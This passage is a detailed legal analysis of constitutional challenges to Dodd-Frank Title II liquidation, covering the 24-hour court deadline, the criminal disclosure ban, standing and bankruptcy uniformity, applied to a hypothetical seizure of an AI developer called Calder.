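If the judge has not ruled after 24 hours, the petition succeeds without a judge's approval. The time limit for appeal then runs from the date the court's decision is "deemed rendered", so the law treats the court as having made a decision that no judge made. This is the strongest part of the Article III objection.

The closest precedent is *Miller v. French* (2000), about long-running court orders that govern prison conditions. A 1996 law let prison officials ask a judge to end such an order. If the judge had not ruled after 30 days, the order was automatically suspended until the judge did. The Supreme Court upheld this deadline but left open whether a time limit could be so severe that it would violate the separation of powers. Justice Souter wrote separately that the law might raise a serious problem when a judge had too little time, and asked, in a passage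 that Scott quotes, "whether Congress has in practical terms assumed the judicial function".

Title II is more severe in two respects. A Title II judge cannot postpone the deadline, while the prison judge could postpone the suspension for up to 60 days for good cause, according to the Justice Department's *US v French petition*, making the real limit about three months. A Title II judge also has no decision left to make once the deadline passes, but a late ruling by the prison judge still ended the suspension.

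In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the estate of a pardoned Confederate supporter had won payment for cotton that federal officials had seized and sold. While the government's appeal was pending, Congress told the courts to treat such pardons as proof of disloyalty and dismiss the claims. The Supreme Court refused, partly because Congress was telling judges how to decide a case in which the government was a party.

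The Court read *Klein* narrowly in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016). Victims of terrorism wanted to collect their judgments against Iran from about $1.75 billion in bond assets belonging to its central bank. Congress passed a law that applied only to that case, identified by docket number, and made the victims almost certain to win. The Court upheld the law, six to two, because Congress had changed the legal standard and left a judge to apply the new standard to the facts.

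*Bank Markazi* helps the government defend the first three limits. If Congress can write a law that one side is nearly sure to win under, it can probably also narrow the questions before the judge and favor the Secretary's answers. The case offers little support for the deadline, because a petition may succeed by default before any judge has applied the law to the facts. *Klein* doesn't settle the matter for the critics either, because Congress set the Title II deadline in advance as a general rule and did not order courts to decide a pending case in the government's favor.

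The government can reply that judges often work this fast. They issue search warrants within hours, and during the steel strike of 1959, a district judge granted the government an injunction the day after it asked for one. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the law behind the injunction would make the courts "a rubber stamp for the President" if judges could not weigh the need for an injunction themselves. Merrill notes that the other justices read the law differently but did not dispute that a law preventing judges from weighing that need would be unconstitutional.

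These examples show that Title II is a problem because a seizure begins if the judge does not act in time, not just because the judge must decide quickly. A judge who needs another day to consider a warrant can take it, and the police must wait. Federal law even lets the Attorney General start some emergency intelligence wiretaps without a warrant, but the government must apply to a judge within seven days and end the wiretap if it does not get approval.

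### The four limits together

The limits do more damage together than separately. Suppose the Treasury's petition against Calder depends on the value of thousands of its loans, and after 23 hours the judge has checked a tenth of them. The judge doesn't yet know whether the Treasury's valuation is arbitrary, and approving the petition would mean endorsing figures that nobody outside the government has checked. Scott writes that a judge in this position can either decide that so much paperwork cannot be arbitrary or let the time run out.

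Refiling makes this worse for the company, because the Secretary needs to win only once. If Calder had an independent 70 percent chance of defeating each petition, its chance of defeating three in a row would be about 34 percent. The real chance would probably be lower, since the Secretary learns from each refusal.

The Article III problem would matter little if Calder had plainly run out of cash, because the approval would then be a real decision. A court might therefore uphold Title II in general but refuse to apply the deadline in a case too complicated to decide in a day. It could also strike out automatic approval and keep the rest of the law, so that the judge would still have to aim for 24 hours but a late ruling would count. That would remove most of the Article III problem, but it would lengthen the wait in the cases where a run on the company might already be under way.

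### Reading the statute to save it

Judges usually prefer to read a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, if the wording allows it. Merrill considers several such readings of Title II.

The most convincing reading of the statute would let a company raise constitutional objections in its answer to the petition, although section 5382 mentions only the two findings. Courts presume that they can hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court let a fired CIA employee bring such claims even though the law gave the agency's director almost complete freedom to dismiss people. Merrill finds nothing in Title II nearly clear enough to bar these claims.

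The government could point to the law behind the 2008 rescue fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review and related matters*, courts may not block certain actions by the Treasury Secretary "other than to remedy a violation of the Constitution". Congress had therefore written such an exception before, but left it out of Title II. The omission is weak evidence when judges require a clear statement, so the company would probably win this point.

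Winning it would be of little use without time to argue the constitutional question. Merrill suggests that the judge could suspend the deadline for a few days while the case remained under seal. Title II bans a stay "pending appeal", which leaves some room to argue that a stay before the ruling is allowed. But a petition succeeds automatically if the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, and in *Miller* the Supreme Court read a similar automatic provision as barring judges from suspending it. A judge who wanted more time would therefore probably have to hold that the Constitution required it, and Merrill admits that this means rewriting the statute before deciding whether it is valid.

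The ban on stays pending appeal creates another problem. If it meant that a higher court could never undo a receivership, the appeal would produce only an advisory opinion, which Article III courts may not give. Merrill, crediting Ron Levin, reads "pending" to mean that judges cannot stop the liquidation during the appeal but can set the receivership aside once the appeal is over.

A bolder reading would use the Administrative Procedure Act to review the Secretary's other five findings. That act lets a person affected by a final agency decision sue when there is no other adequate remedy in court. Merrill imagines a judge hearing the case quickly and under seal. He concedes that he would normally reject the idea, because a law that lists two reviewable findings implies that the rest are not reviewable, but he thinks the constitutional doubts make the question closer. Review would work best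 for a concrete finding, such as whether a regulator had ordered the company to convert its debt, and worst for a prediction about financial stability. Even so, Congress expressly limited the appeals courts to the same two findings, and it is hard to see why it would have done that if a company could get all seven reviewed by filing a different kind of lawsuit.

### What Loper Bright changes

For 40 years, when a statute was ambiguous, judges generally had to accept a reasonable interpretation by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. This could affect one of the two questions in a Title II case, whether the target is a "financial company".

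The Court based *Loper Bright* on the Administrative Procedure Act, but Title II has its own standard, under which the judge asks whether the Secretary's determination that a company "satisfies the definition of a financial company" is arbitrary and capricious. The government could argue that Congress wanted judges to defer on the whole determination, including the meaning of the definition. Title II omits the words "not in accordance with law", which Congress had included in the 2008 rescue law, and this omission gives the argument some support.

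The argument would probably fail. In *Loper Bright* the Court treated the arbitrary and capricious test as a standard for reviewing facts and policy, not law. Judges also usually assume that Congress uses a familiar legal phrase in its usual sense. The government's reading would also make the Article III problem as bad as it could be, because a judge might have to approve a seizure based on a legal interpretation the judge thought was wrong.

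*Loper Bright* still leaves the agencies considerable influence, because Congress may give an agency the power to fill in details. Title II relies on the Federal Reserve to determine which activities are financial and tells the FDIC to write the regulation on the 85 percent test. In Calder's case, the judge would decide independently whether the FDIC had stayed within that power when it listed financial data processing. The judge would then defer to the Treasury's determination of whether Calder's payment business counts as financial data processing, as long as that determination was reasonable.

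The change would matter more if officials tried to stretch Title II to cover a new kind of company. Suppose the Treasury counted an AI developer's chatbot subscriptions as financial revenue whenever the customer was a bank. Before 2024, it might have asked the judge to accept this as a reasonable reading of the statute. Now the judge would probably have to decide whether it was the best reading, which it almost certainly is not.

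### Why a consenting company never sees a judge

These limits do not affect a company that consents, because its case never reaches a judge. Congress had a constitutional reason to keep such cases out of court, since an Article III court has no dispute to decide when the company and the Treasury want the same outcome. The Supreme Court dismissed a case on this ground in 1971, when both sides argued that a law against school busing was valid.

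The rule is less strict than that example suggests. In its 2010 opinion, the Department of Justice considered two kinds of unopposed request besides search warrants. In *Pope v. United States* (1944), a contractor sued for payment after Congress had in effect agreed to pay him an amount that a court would calculate. The Supreme Court found a real case because he was enforcing a debt and the government could still have disputed the facts and the arithmetic. In *Tutun v. United States* (1926), the Court let judges grant unopposed citizenship applications because the government could always have opposed them. By contrast, the department's lawyers saw nothing left to dispute once a company had agreed to a receivership.

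They were less sure about a company that failed to appear, and called that question close. Congress avoided the question by letting the Secretary skip the court whenever the board "acquiesces or consents".

To protect the shareholders of a company that consents to receivership, Congress would have to let shareholders or creditors contest the receivership themselves, as creditors can in an ordinary bankruptcy. Sending every petition to a judge would not be enough, because the company and the Treasury would still agree.

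## The First Amendment and the criminal ban on disclosure

While a judge considers the Treasury's petition against Calder, the company's directors could go to prison for telling outsiders that the case exists. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and critics of Title II's secrecy can argue that the government therefore may not punish a company for truthfully saying that the government is suing it. They can also argue that the public has a First Amendment right to see the proceeding. A court could accept one argument and reject the other, for example by keeping the hearing closed but letting the directors talk about it.

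### What the ban covers

The ban, a single sentence in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to recklessly disclose the Secretary's determination, the petition or the fact that the court case is pending. It does not stop anyone from discussing the company's finances. On Friday evening, Calder's chief executive could announce that lenders had refused to renew their loans and that Calder might not be able to pay them on Wednesday. That announcement alone might start a run. But she could not say that the Treasury had decided to seize the company.

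Because the ban applies to "a person", it covers a director's husband or a newspaper reporter as well as the officials and lawyers in the case. Most gag rules bind only the people who receive an order or take part in a proceeding.

The word "recklessly" is harder to interpret. In criminal law, people generally act recklessly if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but Title II doesn't specify which risk counts. It could be the risk that the secret will get out. In that case, a lawyer who discussed the petition loudly on a train would be guilty, and so would a director who told someone on purpose. It could instead be the risk that the disclosure will cause harm, such as a run, and then a director who told a trustworthy person for a good reason would have a defense.

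The second reading makes more sense, because the first would make it a crime for the company to brief its own trial lawyers. Judges who wanted to avoid a constitutional problem would probably choose the second reading too. But a director who relied on it to make a phone call on Friday night would risk five years in prison if the courts rejected it.

The ban on disclosing that a case is pending lapses when the case is over, but the ban on disclosing the determination and the petition has no stated end. The company's best argument for an implied end date comes from the same section, which requires the judge to rule "without any prior public disclosure". The word "prior" suggests that Congress was worried about leaks before the ruling.

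### A director who tells a shareholder

Suppose a Calder director phones an investor who owns 9 percent of the shares, hoping she will lend the company money. The closest precedent comes from the appeals court that would hear a Title II appeal.

In January 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account. A judge also barred Twitter from disclosing the warrant to anyone for 180 days. Twitter wanted to tell Trump and argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. Judge Pan (2023) rejected that argument for a unanimous court in *In re Sealed Case*. She assumed that the order had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a restriction narrowly tailored to serve it. She held that the order passed because a judge had found that disclosure would endanger the investigation, the order had a time limit, and it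 covered only what Twitter had learned from the government, so Twitter could still talk about the investigation in general.

Much of this reasoning would help the government against Calder's director, who knew about the petition only because the Secretary had to notify the company. Twitter had also proposed telling one of Trump's representatives in confidence. Pan rejected this, partly because a judge would have had to decide whether that person could keep a secret. A judge would have the same difficulty deciding whether Calder's investor could keep one.

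But Twitter was holding records about somebody else, whereas Calder is the defendant. Merrill testified that he knew of no precedent for punishing a defendant for telling the truth about the government's case against it. He imagined a company that believes it is on the President's "enemies list" because it gave nothing to his reelection campaign. Its only hope may be to tell the press. The two findings the judge reviews don't concern the President's motives, so the company might have no chance to make the accusation in court, and making it in public would mean revealing the petition.

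A court would probably uphold the ban against a director who tipped off a shareholder during the weekend of the hearing, but it would be much more reluctant to send someone to prison for accusing the President of abusing his power.

### A journalist who receives a leak

Suppose instead that a Treasury employee gives the petition to a reporter, who publishes it on Saturday morning. The employee has a weak defense, because people who take government jobs accept some duty to keep official secrets. Merrill thinks this duty justifies applying the ban to Treasury and FDIC officials and court staff.

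The reporter has a strong defense. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed a newspaper company's conviction for accurately reporting that a state commission was secretly investigating a judge. The Court thought the state could prevent much of the harm from disclosure by guarding its secrets better. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), it protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a teachers' pay dispute, because he played no part in the recording and the subject mattered to the public.

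The government would answer that a newspaper story about a judge does not start a bank run. The argument is serious because the harm from the Calder story could begin within minutes and spread to other lenders. But neither the Secretary nor the court has to find that a leak in this case would cause such harm, and without that finding, the reporter's conviction would be unlikely to be upheld.

### A company that speaks afterward

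By Monday morning everyone knows that the FDIC controls Calder. A former director now wants to tell a newspaper that the judge refused the Treasury's first petition on Saturday, a refusal the government has not announced.

In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), a Florida reporter had testified to a grand jury, which meets in secret to decide whether to charge someone with a crime. State law barred him from ever revealing his testimony. The Supreme Court held that Florida could not enforce that ban once the grand jury's term had ended. The decision helps the former director, but the reporter knew the facts before he testified, while the director learned of the petition only by being a party to the case. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that a state might have more power over what a witness learns only by being a witness. Still, the government would struggle to explain what the director's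 silence was protecting after the seizure.

The government has a better argument for continued silence if it loses. If the Secretary gives up after Saturday's refusal, Calder stays open and nobody announces anything. News that the Treasury had thought Calder was failing could still start a run a month later. But read literally, the ban would stop Calder's directors from ever telling their shareholders that the government had tried to seize the company and failed. A court would be very unlikely to accept the ban without a time limit.

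### How other gag rules compare

Title II's ban resembles several other secrecy rules, but it covers more people than they do and involves less supervision by a judge.

| Rule | Who must keep quiet | For how long | What a judge decides about secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title II | Anyone | No stated end | Nothing |
| Florida's grand jury law before *Butterworth* | Witnesses, among others | Forever | Nothing in advance |
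| National security letters | The company that receives the letter | Often years | Whether the FBI has a good reason, if the company objects |
| Orders attached to warrants and subpoenas | The company that receives the order | As long as the judge orders, such as 180 days | Whether there is reason to believe disclosure would cause one of five listed harms |

The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval. In 2004 it sent one to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small New York internet company. The letter barred him from telling anyone about it. The ban lasted more than ten years, according to Jaffer (2015) in *A Decade-Old Gag Order, Lifted*.

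In the internet company's lawsuit, *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI must start the court review of gag orders instead of leaving that to recipients, according to the ABA Journal's *Letters of the Law*. A senior official's statement that disclosure might endanger national security was not conclusive. Professor Thomas Merrill considers national security letters perhaps the closest comparison to Title II. He suggests that the Treasury, like the FBI, may have to prove the need for secrecy in each case. Congress seems to have assumed that secrecy is always necessary, but if the markets already know that a company is insolvent, news of a petition might do little further harm.

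Courts have also insisted that judges make this decision themselves. In 2023 a judge let prosecutors in one investigation attach a gag order, for a year, to any subpoena for user records whenever they concluded that disclosure would cause harm. Garcia (2025), in *In re Sealed Case*, held that this was unlawful because the statute required the court to make that finding. The ruling does not directly help a company facing a Title II petition, because Title II requires no such finding and the court did not reach the First Amendment. But Garcia also noted that the need for secrecy can end during the year as facts change, which is a good reason to object to a ban with no end date.

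Merrill argues that most other secrecy rules either rest on consent or cover preliminary steps that a later proceeding can reverse. The Twitter decision, issued ten years after his testimony, weakens his point about consent, since Twitter had not agreed to keep quiet. Even gag rules based on consent have become controversial. For more than 50 years, the SEC required defendants who settled with it not to deny its accusations publicly. In March 2026, Little, Chenoweth and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to review that rule. The SEC rescinded it in May, according to Law360's *How End Of SEC 'Gag Rule' Affects Free Speech Certiorari Bid* (2026).

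### Whether the public can see the case

The public's right to attend court comes from criminal cases. In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), a judge had closed a murder trial at the defendant's request, and the prosecutor had not objected. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment gives the public a right to attend criminal trials. In *Press-Enterprise v. Superior Court* (1986), it extended the right to preliminary hearings in California and told courts to ask whether the public has traditionally been able to attend that kind of proceeding and whether public access helps it work well. If the right applies, a judge may close the proceeding only after making specific findings that closure is necessary and no broader than it must be.

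The Supreme Court has never decided whether this right covers civil cases such as a Title II petition, but several federal appeals courts have held that it does. In *Publicker Industries v. Cohen* (1984), the appeals court in Philadelphia refused to let a company close a hearing just because bad news might lower its share price. The appeals court in Washington has been more cautious, holding in 1985 that reporters had no First Amendment right to see documents in a private civil case before judgment.

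History could support either side, since bankruptcy courts are normally open but officials have long seized banks in private. The second part of the test favors the government until the court rules, because an open hearing could cause the run that Title II is meant to prevent, and favors the public afterward. Merrill compares a Title II hearing to a closed trial, because liquidation follows and the public never gets an open hearing on whether the seizure was justified. A grand jury's charges normally lead to a public trial. The sealed papers and the judge's written reasons may be the only records anyone can use to check what the court did.

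Separately from the First Amendment, judges have long recognized a common-law right to inspect court records. The right came up in MetLife's lawsuit over its designation, when the advocacy group Better Markets asked to see the sealed parts of the briefs and more than 1,900 pages of evidence. The trial judge refused, relying on a Dodd-Frank provision that requires regulators to keep companies' data confidential. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Garland (2017) reversed that decision and held that the trial judge had to weigh six factors, including the public's need for the documents and the harm that disclosure might cause.

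Title II is different because it expressly requires a sealed petition and a confidential hearing. Rogers (2026), in *In re Application of the United States*, confirmed that the common-law right gives way when Congress has addressed the issue directly. The case concerned a grand jury subpoena for the phone and email records of Jason Foster, a Senate investigator. Google could not tell him about the subpoena until 2023, six years after receiving it, and the court kept most of the government's requests for secrecy sealed even though the investigation was over.

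But those requests came under a rule that keeps grand jury records sealed for as long as necessary. Title II requires the Secretary to file the petition under seal but does not specify how long the seal lasts. A newspaper could therefore argue that the six-factor test applies once the judge has ruled. Courts sometimes unseal such files over the government's objection. In May 2026 a federal judge unsealed the docket in a grand jury subpoena dispute at the request of Fulton County, Georgia, according to *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2026).

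### Whether a narrower ban would work

The government's best defense of the ban is that it lasts about a day, which is a small burden compared with a financial panic. Twitter had to keep quiet for months, and Google for years. Calder's directors have to keep three facts secret only until the judge rules, and if they don't, lenders across the country might start withdrawing their money.

The government's argument is convincing for the weekend of the hearing, but the ban Congress wrote is not limited to one day. Even in Calder's case, the silence lasts almost 47 hours because the Secretary refiles, and further refilings could extend it. The argument also does not justify punishing a reporter or silencing a company that has won.

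Congress could write a rule that fits the argument better. The ban could end when the FDIC announces the receivership. If the petition fails, the ban could end ten days later unless a judge finds that disclosure is still likely to cause a run. It could cover only people who learned of the case in confidence from the government, the court or the company. It could also let the company talk to lawyers and to possible lenders who promise secrecy. The judge could check at the start whether the news was already public.

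This narrower ban would be nearly as effective. Ending it after the seizure would do the government almost no harm. Exempting journalists would carry some risk, because a newspaper could publish a leak during the hearing. But prosecuting the reporter months later would not stop the run, and the leaker would still face prison. The exception for lenders is the riskiest, since every call to a lender could produce another leak. But that exception might also have saved Calder, whose investors could have moved faster if they had known about the petition.

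Merrill prefers to move the court hearing until after the seizure. The company would then not know about the seizure beforehand and would have nothing to disclose. That would prevent a run at least as well, so he concludes that the present ban is not narrowly tailored. But it would make the ban unnecessary by taking away the company's only chance to stop the seizure in advance. A judge who objected only to the ban could limit when and to whom it applies, without deciding whether Congress should have put the hearing later.

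## Who can challenge the law, and when

No court has decided whether Title II is constitutional. Federal courts rule on a law only when someone can show that it has harmed them or is about to, and that is hard to show for a power no Treasury Secretary has used.

### The states' lawsuit

The one large case about Title II is *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*, which a small Texas bank and two advocacy groups filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on June 21, 2012. The attorneys general of Michigan, Oklahoma and South Carolina joined that September, Law360 reported. Alabama, Georgia, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, Texas and West Virginia followed in February 2013, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Eight More States Join Constitutional Challenge to Dodd-Frank Act* (2013). The bank challenged several parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, but the states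 challenged only Title II.

The states sued as lenders because their pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies, so they would become creditors if one failed. They objected to the FDIC's power to pay some creditors more than others of the same rank, which bankruptcy law generally does not allow. West Virginia complained that officials could put other creditors ahead of it and endanger millions of dollars in pension money, according to Troutman's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB Expands to Include 11 States*.

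The complaint made three constitutional claims: that Congress had delegated too much power to the Secretary with too little guidance, that Title II denied companies and creditors due process, and that it broke the Constitution's rule that bankruptcy laws must be uniform. The delegation claim was probably the weakest. Merrill notes that the Supreme Court accepts almost any standard Congress sets for officials, and thinks the seven findings Title II requires are more than enough.

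Before a judge could consider the states' challenge, the states had to show standing, which requires a concrete injury, existing or imminent, that the law caused and a court could remedy. The dispute also had to be ripe, so it could not depend on events that might never happen.

The states argued that Congress had injured them on the day the law took effect by removing a right that came with their bonds, the right to equal treatment in bankruptcy. They said a rational investor would prefer a bond that still had that right. This argument cleverly turned a possible future loss into a present one, but the states did not show that any of their bonds had lost value.

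Judge Ellen Segal Huvelle (2013) dismissed the case on August 1, 2013. She held that the states had no property right in how Congress had arranged the Bankruptcy Code. They would lose money only if a company whose bonds they held was failing, the Secretary chose to use Title II, and they recovered less than they would have in bankruptcy. She thought some creditors might do better under Title II even if the FDIC favored others, as Calder's bondholders did compared with a Chapter 7 sale.

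In July 2015, Judge Brett Kavanaugh of the federal appeals court in Washington revived the bank's claims against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *State Natl Bank of Big Spring v. Jacob Lew* (2015), because the Bureau already regulated the bank and the bank was spending money to comply with its rules. He agreed with Huvelle that the states could not sue over Title II. If they could, he reasoned, virtually any investor could challenge any bankruptcy law without waiting for a bankruptcy.

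Merrill had predicted this result, and Kavanaugh quoted his article. Merrill had also thought that the states might have a somewhat better chance than private investors, since the Supreme Court said in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue. Kavanaugh's opinion gave them no advantage. That seems reasonable, because a state pension fund holding a bond is in much the same position as any other bondholder.

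Kavanaugh added in a footnote that the states could try to raise their constitutional arguments if a liquidation ever injured them, and that the government accepted this. The ruling therefore left all three claims undecided.

### A company that sees the seizure coming

The company facing seizure would have a better claim to standing than its bondholders. If Calder learned that the Treasury was preparing a petition, it could sue the Secretary before the petition was filed. Merrill thinks this would be the best way to challenge Title II if the company could establish standing, because the 24-hour limit and the secrecy rules would not yet apply, and there would be no receiver for the law to protect.

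To establish standing, Calder would have to show that the seizure was "certainly impending". The Federal Reserve and FDIC boards would vote in private, so Calder might have no proof until the Secretary notified it. In the invented timeline, it would then have two and a half hours to write and file a constitutional lawsuit before the petition.

Suing earlier could start a run on Calder, because a public complaint would allege that the Treasury was about to seize the company. Calder could ask the court to seal the complaint, but it would still need evidence that the threat was real.

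A healthy financial company would probably have no more success challenging Title II than the states did because, unlike the Bureau's rules, Title II requires very little of a company until the government decides that it is failing.

### Raising the Constitution at the hearing

Standing stops being a problem once the Secretary files the petition, because the government is then trying to seize the company. Calder could argue in defense that the law is unconstitutional, and the judge would probably hear the argument.

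The judge would have only 24 hours to consider Calder's finances and new questions about due process, Article III and the First Amendment. If the judge did not rule in that time, the petition would succeed automatically.

Calder could repeat its arguments on appeal, where there is no fixed deadline, but the FDIC would be liquidating the company in the meantime. The government would also have a better argument for excluding constitutional questions. Merrill points out that Title II uses more emphatic language for appeals than for the first hearing: review "shall be limited" to the two reviewable findings. An appeals court might still decide that those words are not clear enough to bar constitutional claims.

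Creditors and shareholders could not use this route, because they would not know about the hearing. The company could not use it either if its board consented to the receivership.

### Suing after the FDIC takes over

By Monday morning, Calder's shareholders would know about the seizure and could show a clear injury. They could ask a federal court to stop the receiver on constitutional grounds. But section 5390(e) bars courts from acting to "restrain or affect the exercise of powers or functions of the receiver" unless Title II provides otherwise.

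Merrill thinks this would block claims that the receiver was taking property or that Title II was not a uniform bankruptcy law, but that challenges to the appointment itself might survive, because they contest the court proceeding and not the powers the receiver gained from it. The government would reply that canceling the appointment "affects" those powers by ending them all. On the wording alone, the government has the stronger argument.

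The shareholders could answer that section 5390(e) does not mention the Constitution. When the states argued that Title II would stop them from raising their claims after a liquidation, Huvelle said they were wrong and cited cases in which courts heard constitutional challenges despite limits on judicial review. But neither she nor Kavanaugh said that a court could halt a liquidation. A court could hear the shareholders' arguments and still conclude that it could award them only money.

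Merrill suggests another way to challenge the receivership, a motion under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside a final judgment for reasons such as fraud or because the judgment is void. Someone could return to the district court and argue that it had approved the receivership through an unconstitutional procedure. The 24-hour limit and the disclosure ban would not apply, but the motion would have to come within a reasonable time, and for some grounds within a year.

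Merrill's draft does not discuss some difficulties with this route. Rule 60(b) relief is available only to "a party or its legal representative", and the shareholders and creditors were not parties. Calder was a party, but the FDIC now controls it. Title II lets the old board appeal in the company's name, but it is uncertain whether a judge would extend that right to a Rule 60(b) motion. If the board had consented to the receivership, there would be no judgment to set aside. Even a successful motion might come after the FDIC had sold the most valuable parts of the business.

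### Whether money later is enough

Whichever route a challenger chose, the government would probably argue that the court didn't need to stop the liquidation. Courts don't usually issue emergency orders to prevent a loss that money can repair, and creditors and shareholders stand to lose mostly money. They could sue the United States after the liquidation under the Tucker Act, which covers claims that the government took property without paying for it.

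The government's best precedent is the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). Congress had passed a law to reorganize bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and required them to keep operating at a loss in the meantime. Investors argued that these losses were using up their property, and a lower court blocked parts of the law. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the investors could sue for compensation under the Tucker Act.

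Merrill accepts this answer for takings claims but not for most others. If the government had no authority to seize Calder, payment would not make the seizure lawful, and nobody could put the company back together after the FDIC had sold it. He argues that a court should therefore decide a credible challenge to the government's authority before the liquidation.

The government's answer is strongest against bondholders, who wanted only to be repaid with interest. It is much weaker against the owners of a solvent AI developer, who would lose control of a growing business. Experts might disagree about the business's value by hundreds of billions of dollars, and a court would have to settle on a figure years after the company had ceased to exist in its old form.

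Secured creditors have the best takings claims, because the Supreme Court treats a lender's interest in specific collateral as property. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Court held that the government had to pay suppliers for destroying their liens on boats they had helped to build. Title II mostly avoids the problem by letting secured lenders rely on their collateral. The House bill would have cut some secured claims by up to 10 percent if the government was not fully repaid, but Congress dropped the idea, and in 2011 the council of regulators advised against reviving it. Merrill identifies a remaining gap in how Title II treats a creditor that also owes the failed company money. Such a creditor can normally subtract one debt from the other, and bankruptcy law treats this right as a secured claim, but Title II does not. A creditor who lost money because of the difference might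 sue for compensation.

### Whether Title II is a uniform bankruptcy law

Of the states' three claims, only the uniformity claim concerns the content of Title II more than its procedure. The Constitution lets Congress make "uniform Laws on the subject of Bankruptcies throughout the United States". Critics say Title II breaks this rule in how it treats both creditors and companies.

The states objected that the FDIC can pay one bondholder more than another. Few scholars find this convincing. In *Dodd-Frank's Constitutionality*, Levitin (2015) argued that the original meaning of the Bankruptcy Clause gives no basis for reading "uniform" as equal treatment of all similar creditors. Merrill points out that Congress could pass a law requiring every bankrupt company's creditors to draw lots for payment, which would be a terrible law but would apply the same way everywhere.

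The complaint that Title II treats similar companies unequally is more serious. Suppose two lenders have identical finances, and the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver for one and leaves the other to bankruptcy. The first must be liquidated, while the second might reorganize under its existing managers. The Secretary's choice depends mostly on findings that Title II does not let judges review.

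The main precedent is *Railway Labor Executives' Assn. v. Gibbons*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1982. Congress had passed a law requiring the bankrupt Rock Island Railroad to pay benefits to employees whom other railroads did not hire. The Court struck down the law, holding that Congress may not write a bankruptcy law for a single debtor, though it may treat different classes of debtor differently and address a problem confined to one region. The Court believed that the framers wanted to prevent such private laws, which some states had been passing.

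Title II is written as a general law, but Merrill argues that it comes close to being a special law for one company. If Congress cannot make special rules for one company, it should not be able to give the Treasury Secretary that power. Title II might also be used so rarely that each use works like a law for a single company. Merrill still doubts that a court would strike it down on this ground, because Congress wrote both the bankruptcy rules and the Title II rules in advance, and the Secretary only chooses between them.

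Stephen Lubben's *Liquidation Authority and the Bankruptcy Clause* (2013) is more dismissive of the uniformity objection. Lubben notes that the Supreme Court upheld the railroad law of the 1970s although it covered only the Northeast, and that American bankruptcy law has long offered different procedures to different debtors. An individual today may have as many as four to choose from. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks uniformity means a single procedure, but a weaker answer to Merrill, because the debtor usually chooses the procedure in ordinary bankruptcy, while a government official chooses it under Title II.

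Merrill, Lubben and Levitin all wrote before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Siegel v. Fitzgerald* (2022), which gave the uniformity rule more force. In 2017 Congress had sharply raised the fees that large companies paid during a Chapter 11 case, but exempted companies that filed in either of two states. The trustee winding up the electronics retailer Circuit City challenged the difference, and the Court unanimously held it unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Siegel v. Fitzgerald* (2022) counts this as only the Court's fourth opinion on uniformity.

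*Siegel* helps critics of Title II because it shows that a law covering many companies can still fail the test. But the Court objected to arbitrary differences based on geography, and Title II applies the same way in every state. The government could also argue that Title II's distinction between companies is not arbitrary, since the Secretary must find that the particular company's failure would endanger the financial system. A court would probably uphold Title II on this point, although it would have more to consider than in 2014.

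The government could argue that Title II rests on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, which has no uniformity requirement. Lubben notes that Congress never said which power it was using. But the Court rejected this kind of argument in *Gibbons*, because it would let Congress escape the uniformity rule whenever it liked. The Court described bankruptcy law as any law that distributes a debtor's property among creditors, which Title II does. The government also lost in *Siegel*, where, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Resolves Split on U.S. Trustee Fees*, it argued that the fee increase was an administrative law outside the uniformity rule.

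The commerce argument would be much stronger for a law about AI developers. If the government took control of a solvent company to prevent it from doing something dangerous, and its creditors were still paid on time, the law would not be distributing a debtor's property, so the uniformity rule would probably not apply. The rule could apply if Congress copied Title II's liquidation and claims process along with its seizure power, and the risk would be greatest if only one developer met the law's definition.

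### The first ruling may come in an emergency

Merrill doesn't expect Title II's constitutional problems to come up until the government uses the law, and he warns that a challenge at that point could deepen the crisis the law is supposed to contain. If the judge struck Title II down on a Saturday, the Treasury might have no other orderly way to close Calder before the markets opened. A decision to uphold it might be based on a few hours' thought about questions that scholars have debated for years.

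There would also be little case law to rely on. Several appeals courts often consider a controversial law before the Supreme Court does, and their disagreements help clarify the issues. Law360 pointed out that this is unlikely with Title II, because every petition goes to the same court in Washington and every appeal goes to the court above it.

A seizure law for AI developers would have the same weakness if Congress meant it for rare use and it required nothing of developers in the meantime. Developers could challenge the law as soon as it passed, but a court would probably tell them, as it told the states, to wait until the government had used it.

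The Texas bank's success suggests a partial way around this. If the law also imposed duties that cost developers money now, such as reporting where they store copies of their models, they could probably challenge those duties immediately. But the courts in *Big Spring* considered standing separately for each claim, so a judge might rule on the reporting duty and leave the seizure power for later. The first judge to decide whether the government could lawfully seize an AI developer might then have to rule while officials warned that every hour of delay was dangerous.

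## Emergency powers over AI developers used and proposed in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two of the most advanced AI models off the market without a law written for that purpose. Over the following months, members of Congress introduced several bills to authorize such action. None of the published texts and summaries provides for a receiver. Most proposals would let officials stop a model but leave the developer's managers in charge, although one bill would take half of the company's shares.

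### What the government did in June

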